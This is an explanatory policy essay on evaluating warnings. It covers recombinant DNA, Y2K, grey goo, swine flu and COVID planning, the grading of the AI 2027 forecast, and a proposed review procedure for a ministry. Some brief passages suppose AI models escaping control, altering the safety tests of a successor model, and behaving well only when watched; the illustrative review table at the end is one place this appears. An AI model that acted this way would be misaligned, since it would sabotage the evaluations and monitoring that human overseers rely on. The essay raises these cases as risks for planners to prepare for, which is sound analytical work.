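Each kind of evidence about whether a warning was justified can mislead. Places that prepared less are often less exposed, or benefit from work done elsewhere. Near misses are hard to count because the people who had them are reluctant to discuss them. There may also be several reasons why a predicted harm did not occur.

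### Gene splicing and Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the altered bacteria could escape the laboratory and spread cancer from person to person. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists asked laboratories around the world to put off certain experiments. The following February about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments.

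The 1974 pause on some recombinant DNA experiments lasted about seven months. The rules that the US National Institutes of Health issued in 1976 were a greater burden on researchers, because they held up some research on tumour viruses for years and required special laboratories for the riskiest work. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter calling for the pause, later regretted signing it.

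No epidemic followed, and the evidence suggests that the original fear was exaggerated. Government scientists put DNA from a mouse virus into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. From 1979 the National Institutes of Health relaxed the rules, and laboratories did many more of these experiments with less protection. If the rules had been preventing an epidemic, one should have occurred then.

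The pause was still a reasonable decision, because nobody had done the mouse experiments in 1974 and seven months was a small delay to accept for time to think. The organisers' worse failing was leaving biological weapons off the agenda. At about the same time, the Soviet Union was setting up a large secret programme to develop them, partly with the new genetic methods.

### The year 2000 problem

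Programmers had long saved memory by storing years as two digits, so many computers would read 2000 as 1900. In the worst scenarios, banks, power stations and air traffic control would fail together at midnight. Companies and governments spent years checking and rewriting software. Estimates of the worldwide cost start at about $300 billion. When the date arrived, very little went visibly wrong.

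Some of the year-2000 faults were real. Ralph Szygenda, the chief information officer of General Motors, told *Fortune* in 1998 that factory robots had frozen when engineers set their clocks forward to 2000. Faults that repairers missed did harm. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them got wrong Down's syndrome screening results. In 2010, about 30 million German bank cards malfunctioned because their chips could not handle the year.

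The argument that the Y2K warnings were exaggerated rests on countries that did much less to prepare. Australia spent an estimated A$12 billion, while Italy and Russia started late and spent far less. The American government was worried enough to let non-essential embassy staff leave Russia and three of its neighbours before the new year, but the late starters had few serious failures. The Australian economist John Quiggin concluded that much of the spending had been unnecessary, and that fixing many systems after they failed would have been cheaper.

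That comparison is weaker than it looks. The late starters depended less on computers, and a software company's repairs protected customers in Moscow as well as Sydney. They could also learn from other countries which systems were faulty. Their good luck therefore doesn't show what would have happened if everyone had waited. Repairers probably averted serious failures in large systems and spent a good deal of the money checking equipment that would have been fine.

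### Grey goo

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler imagined tiny machines that build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves. If each machine took 1,000 seconds to copy itself, the number would double 36 times in ten hours, reaching about 69 billion. In less than two days they would outweigh the Earth. People called the result "grey goo".

The arithmetic is correct, but the scenario also requires that the machines never run out of energy or materials, and that somebody can build the first one. The computer scientist Bill Joy revived the fear in a widely read essay in 2000, and Michael Crichton put swarms of tiny machines in a novel two years later. The British government then asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to review the whole field. Their 2004 report found no evidence that anyone would build self-copying machines in the foreseeable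 future. It focused far more on the risk that loose nanoparticles might be toxic when inhaled, and advised treating them as new chemicals. Drexler said that year that he regretted the phrase "grey goo" and that useful manufacturing did not need machines that could copy themselves in the wild.

Hardly any government acted specifically against grey goo, so precautions can't explain why it never appeared. The scenario cost little money directly. It did take up attention that could have gone to nanoparticles, although without the fuss perhaps nobody would have commissioned the review. Drexler's machines could in principle still arrive, but the fact that there has been little progress towards the first step in 40 years is much better evidence against this than the absence of a catastrophe over the same period.

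### Swine flu

Britain had spent years planning for a flu pandemic when a new strain, swine flu, reached it in April 2009. In July the government published a reasonable worst case of 65,000 deaths. The government assumed that 30 percent of the population would fall ill and 0.35 percent of those people would die. In a population of about 61 million, that gives roughly 64,000 deaths.

The government cut the figure to 19,000 in September and to 1,000 in October, as evidence showed that the virus was milder. In the end, 457 people died. The first figure was about 140 times the actual death toll, though the government had never presented it as a forecast.

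Preparation probably explains only a small part of the difference. Vaccination began in late October, close to the peak of the second wave, when most people who would catch the virus that year had already caught it or soon would. Poland bought no swine flu vaccine and recorded about 180 deaths among 38 million people, a lower rate than Britain's. The rates are only roughly comparable because countries tested for the virus differently. The virus was mild, and many older people already had some immunity.

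Dame Deirdre Hine led the official review, published in July 2010. She put the cost of preparing and responding at £1.24 billion and judged the response "highly satisfactory". She was less happy with how ministers had used the numbers, because they had hoped for firm predictions before there were data to support any. Modellers, in her words, are not "court astrologers". She wanted the government to explain the likely range of outcomes alongside the worst case and to reconsider how it used the term "worst case". She also wanted vaccine contracts that the government could leave early, because only one of its two main suppliers had agreed to a break clause.

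Hine's advice on vaccine contracts would have saved money without making anyone less safe. A planner who has to order before the facts are known should pay for the right to change the order later.

### The pandemic Britain had not planned for

The government's next pandemic strategy, in 2011, was pessimistic. The government asked local planners to prepare for between 210,000 and 315,000 extra deaths, possibly within 15 weeks. COVID-19 killed about 235,000 people in Britain by the end of 2023, over nearly four years. That toll was within the range planners had been given, but the strategy was designed for influenza.

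The strategy, which was about influenza, assumed that nobody could stop a pandemic and that trying would waste resources. The government therefore concentrated on coping with the sick, using stockpiled antiviral drugs, until a vaccine arrived. That left it with no plan for mass testing and tracing, border quarantine or stay-at-home orders, and the drugs were useless against a coronavirus.

The plans covered other infections only briefly. The public risk register of 2017 suggested that a new infectious disease other than flu might cause up to 100 deaths. In February 2016 health officials had held an exercise, called Alice, about an outbreak of the coronavirus MERS. It raised the right questions, about protective equipment, quarantine and contact tracing. A much bigger exercise that October, called Cygnus, was about flu again, and found that Britain could not cope with a severe pandemic.

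After MERS killed 38 people in South Korea in 2015, the government strengthened its laws, laboratories and tracing teams. By the end of 2020 the country had recorded about 900 deaths from COVID-19, while Britain, with a population less than a third larger, had recorded more than 70,000. Preparation can't account for all of the difference. South Korea's borders were easier to control and its government acted sooner, although one purpose of preparation is to help governments act sooner.

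The British Covid inquiry, under Baroness Hallett, published its first report in July 2024 and concluded that Britain had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". Hallett recommended that the government stop relying on a single reasonable worst case for each kind of risk and assess a wider range of scenarios. She called for a simpler chain of responsibility, a new strategy for the whole of Britain, better data and research, and outside experts to challenge official thinking. She also recommended that the government hold a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, publishing the findings within three months and a plan of action within six, and that an independent body created by law check the whole system. Mengesha and colleagues cite another official review that also recommended a wider range of scenarios, as well as closer study of how one failure leads to another.

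The swine flu review could not have shown that planning for only one disease was a problem, because it assessed whether a flu plan had worked against flu. The plan mostly had, and that result may even have made officials more comfortable with it.

A ministry could repeat this mistake with AI by making its scenario of a runaway model more and more frightening. Raising the number of copies from four to 4,000 would make the scenario worse, but it wouldn't prepare the ministry for a model that never escapes and quietly alters the safety tests for its successor. The AI Futures Project has suggested that the biggest risk of writing a scenario may be anchoring on it too much, since even an author's best guess may not be very likely.

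### Grading AI 2027

The same group has done more than most authors to check its own scenario. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, contains many dated numerical predictions, and the group has graded them publicly.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) converts each numerical prediction into a pace of progress. A score of 1 means that reality is keeping up with the scenario, and 0.5 means that it is moving half as fast. The group had predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025. The best result was 74.5 percent, a gain about a fifth as large as predicted. OpenAI's annual revenue was about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. Overall, the paper estimates that progress was about 65 percent as fast as in the scenario.

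In the scenario, AI takes over AI research during 2027, starting 21 months after publication. At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, the process would start after 32 months, in late 2027, and end in mid-2029.

The overall score depends on how the grader averages. The forecasters averaged within each category first, because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. A simple average of all 15 would have given 75 percent. Their reason is fair, but they gave it after seeing the results. An error in a graph they had shared in 2025, which showed how long a coding task AI could complete, also complicated the grading. Actual progress was 104 percent of the pace in their original model, but 66 percent of the pace on the graph they had shared.

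In August 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario again and found a pace of 70 to 90 percent, up from 65 percent. Some of that improvement may come from a change in the list of predictions. The project dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the one for SWE-bench, which had been far off. It disclosed the change, and graders do need to retire old predictions, but the two figures are not directly comparable because they are based on different lists.

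The story has held up unevenly. The authors consider the early 2026 section, "Coding Automation", very accurate. In the next section, China merges its AI companies, but they see no sign that this has happened. They expected the leading American company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but in February they estimated that the lead was no more than two months. Their guess that China would be about six months behind was close to the measured gap of seven. They also expected the leading company to protect itself against criminal hackers and disgruntled employees, but they doubt that any company has protected itself against AI agents.

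Outsiders disagree about how good this record is. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of results and placed *AI 2027* among the most accurate. Most of the others predicted slower progress than actually occurred. For example, in a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics in about 2054, but by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important ones. *AI 2027* also underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

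In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam looked instead at the work AI does inside AI companies. A chart published with the scenario implied that by late 2026 AI could complete programming tasks that take a person months. At the same 80 percent success rate, Naam puts the figure for real tasks at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Part of the gap arises because the chart measures time for a generally skilled programmer, while a specialist in the relevant code might be ten times faster. But Naam puts the gap at more than a hundredfold, so most of it would remain, and finds that it widened between June and October.

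The two assessments are compatible. AI companies' revenue and their models' test scores have risen about as fast as in the scenario, or faster, but the models still fail at many long, untidy tasks. How much weight each deserves depends on which one determines when AI can do AI research alone, because the whole scenario depends on that timing.

### How the authors moved their dates

The authors' median dates were already later than the year in the title, and they then moved those dates in both directions.

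| When | Who | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Eli Lifland | AI matches top experts at virtually all mental work | 2031 |
| July 2025 | Eli Lifland | The same | 2033 |
| November 2025 | Eli Lifland | The same | 2035 |
| Start of 2026 | Daniel Kokotajlo | A company would rather lose all its programmers than stop using AI to write code | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Daniel Kokotajlo | The same | Mid-2028 |
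| November 2026 | Eli Lifland | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI | 2027 |

Only rows with the same milestone are directly comparable. Before November, Lifland's date for the last milestone was about 2030. Lifland's dates moved later in 2025 because of corrections to the group's model and evidence that AI tools were slowing some programmers down. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) is the source for Kokotajlo's shift in spring 2026.

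Newspapers reported the later dates, and in January 2026 *The Guardian* ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* said that this article and others contained substantial errors. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had studied the original models and expected slower progress, saw the authors move towards its view during 2025 and "snap back" early in 2026.

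The largest move came on November 10, 2026. The testing organisation METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the speed-up. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, a level the scenario doesn't reach until five months later. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of this at under 4 percent.

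All the authors now think that AI will probably be able to replace human AI researchers during 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows its development. They put the chance that AI will be able to automate all office work before 2028 at between 35 and 65 percent. They also want companies to pause or slow their work. Their simpler calculations give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028, and their full model gives February 2027 when they make it match METR's estimate. They have not settled why the model was so far off in August.

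A group that sees something happen after giving it a 4 percent chance should doubt its model as well as its dates, and some of the new dates come from the same model. The evidence behind the update is also hard to check. Naam complains that Anthropic made METR remove the most compelling evidence from its report, and mentions an analysis by two economists who attribute much of the acceleration to higher spending. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a fully automated AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. He thinks people should have moved their dates months earlier on evidence they already had, and warns against any plan that fails if the crucial events come later than 2027.

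Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, brought together Kokotajlo and the more sceptical researcher Ege Erdil. Kokotajlo gave a more than 50 percent chance of an intelligence explosion that takes AI past every human expert before 2029, and Erdil gave about 20 percent. They agreed that either figure is high enough to require a serious plan. As of early December 2026, nobody can judge whether the scenario's central prediction is right, because the year in its title hasn't begun.

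### Wrong date, wrong mechanism, wrong direction

A warning can be wrong in several ways, and they call for different responses.

An error of date occurs when an event arrives earlier or later than predicted. *AI 2027*'s slow start was mostly an error of this kind. The planner keeps the same measures but changes when to pay for them. However, if an event is always predicted to be two years away, the reasoning behind the prediction may be flawed.

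An error of mechanism means that events take a different route from the one predicted. A respiratory disease overwhelmed British hospitals, as planners had feared, but it spread in ways a flu plan did not address. *AI 2027*'s merger of Chinese companies is a smaller example. Planners have to re-examine their measures after such an error, since a treaty designed for one Chinese national project may not work with a dozen competing companies. Adjusting every date for the actual pace of events can't detect this problem, because it assumes that the same events will still happen.

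An error of direction occurs when something predicted to rise falls instead, or the reverse. *AI 2027* assumed that AI was already making research a little faster in early 2025. In a randomised trial METR ran that year, experienced open-source programmers took longer when they could use AI tools. METR's later work found a modest speed-up, so this error probably didn't last. If it had, the scenario would have lost the research speed-up that its later events depend on, and changing the dates would not have helped.

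### What false alarms do to trust

Officials often worry that people will ignore the next warning after a false alarm. Weather forecasters have the most evidence on this "cry wolf" effect, because roughly seven in ten American tornado warnings are false alarms.

Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) compared tornadoes that struck places with different records of false alarms. Where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between places), expected deaths were 12 to 29 percent higher and expected injuries 14 to 32 percent higher. Joseph Trainor and colleagues (2015) found that people in American counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter. Neither study was an experiment, so other differences between the places could be partly responsible.

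Other research found that false alarms had much less effect. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter (1998) asked residents of the Carolina coast about two hurricanes in 1996. Officials had told many of them to leave before the first, which largely missed them, but this false alarm had little influence on whether they left for the second. People have days to check a hurricane forecast for themselves but only minutes to respond to a tornado warning, so with tornadoes they may depend more on the reputation of whoever issues the warning.

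Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015) ran an experiment in which people decided each night whether to salt a town's roads against frost, using advice that sometimes gave false alarms. People made worse decisions when the false alarm rate was very high or very low, since advice with few false alarms misses more frosts. A slight reduction in false alarms made no significant difference. Giving people the probability of frost improved both their decisions and their willingness to follow the advice. This result supports including a probability in a published scenario, at least for readers who will see several warnings.

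Explaining why a predicted disaster didn't happen probably helps, but the direct evidence is thin. John Sorensen, reviewing 20 years of research on warnings in 2000, concluded, mostly from case studies, that false alarms need not reduce people's response if they understand why the alarm was false. In experiments on near misses, Robin Dillon, Catherine Tinsley and Matthew Cronin found that people who had escaped a hurricane by luck tended to feel safer and protect themselves less. The effect weakened or reversed when the description made clear how close the disaster had come. So if an escaped model shuts down because a payment card expired, the ministry should say that the expired card, not the safeguards, stopped it.

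Admitting a change of mind also seems to reduce trust less than being wrong. In experiments by Burgeno and Joslyn (2020), people lost some trust in a snow forecast when it changed from one day to the next, but they lost more when it turned out to be inaccurate. *AI 2027* has looked inconsistent since 2025, but it would probably have lost more credibility by keeping one date throughout.

All of this concerns warnings that people receive often and can check within days. A warning about AI may take years to check, and by then many readers will not remember exactly what it said. They will rely on whoever describes it to them, so the ministry has good reason to keep the original ready.

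### A review the ministry can run

The ministry should start the review before it publishes the scenario, by saving a copy that nobody can edit. Next to each prediction, it should record a probability, a deadline, the evidence that will settle it, the name of whoever made the estimate and the measures that depend on it. Without probabilities, a score is hard to interpret. The State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own yearly predictions and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, or 57 percent with half credit for partial hits. That score would be excellent for bold predictions but poor for safe ones.

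The ministry should keep its plan's signposts in the same file and assign a person to check each one. *AI 2027 Tracker*, an independent website, is a good model. It gives each prediction a page with the original claim, the evidence on both sides, a status such as "On Track" or "Behind", what would change that status, and every earlier update. The ministry should also log near misses and promise companies that it won't publish their names, because otherwise it will hear about very few.

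The next step is to set the review dates. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments will be too slow if AI transforms the economy in the late 2020s. Reviews every six months, with an extra one whenever a signpost appears, would be manageable for a scenario this short. Those who wrote the warning should supply evidence but leave the grading to others. Sarma and colleagues want forecasting bodies to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, and the same reasoning applies to a ministry whose budget depends on its own warning.

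Here is what the review in January 2029 might look like, with invented results.

| What the scenario said | What happened | Kind of error | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 2 to 25 percent chance of an escape lasting a week | None | None established | The estimates fall slightly |
| Cloud providers will check new customers by mid-2027 | They began in March 2028 | Date | The next deadline allows more time |
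| The company's finance department will notice first | Network monitoring caught both attempts | Mechanism | Money moves from checking bills to monitoring networks |
| Escape attempts in tests will increase every year | They fell from nine to three | Direction | Testers find out whether models have improved or have learned to recognise tests |

The last row shows why people should ask what explains a grade before using it to justify a cut. Three attempts instead of nine could mean that the models had become safer, but it could also mean something worse, that they had started behaving well only when they detected signs of being watched.

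The ministry publishes the table within three months, as Hallett recommended for pandemic exercises, and sends it to everyone who received the original warning. It also states in advance what would make it withdraw the scenario, such as independent testers finding at three reviews in a row that the best models can't complete an essential step. Withdrawing a scenario includes closing the duty desk's special line and letting the shutdown law expire, unless another scenario still needs them.
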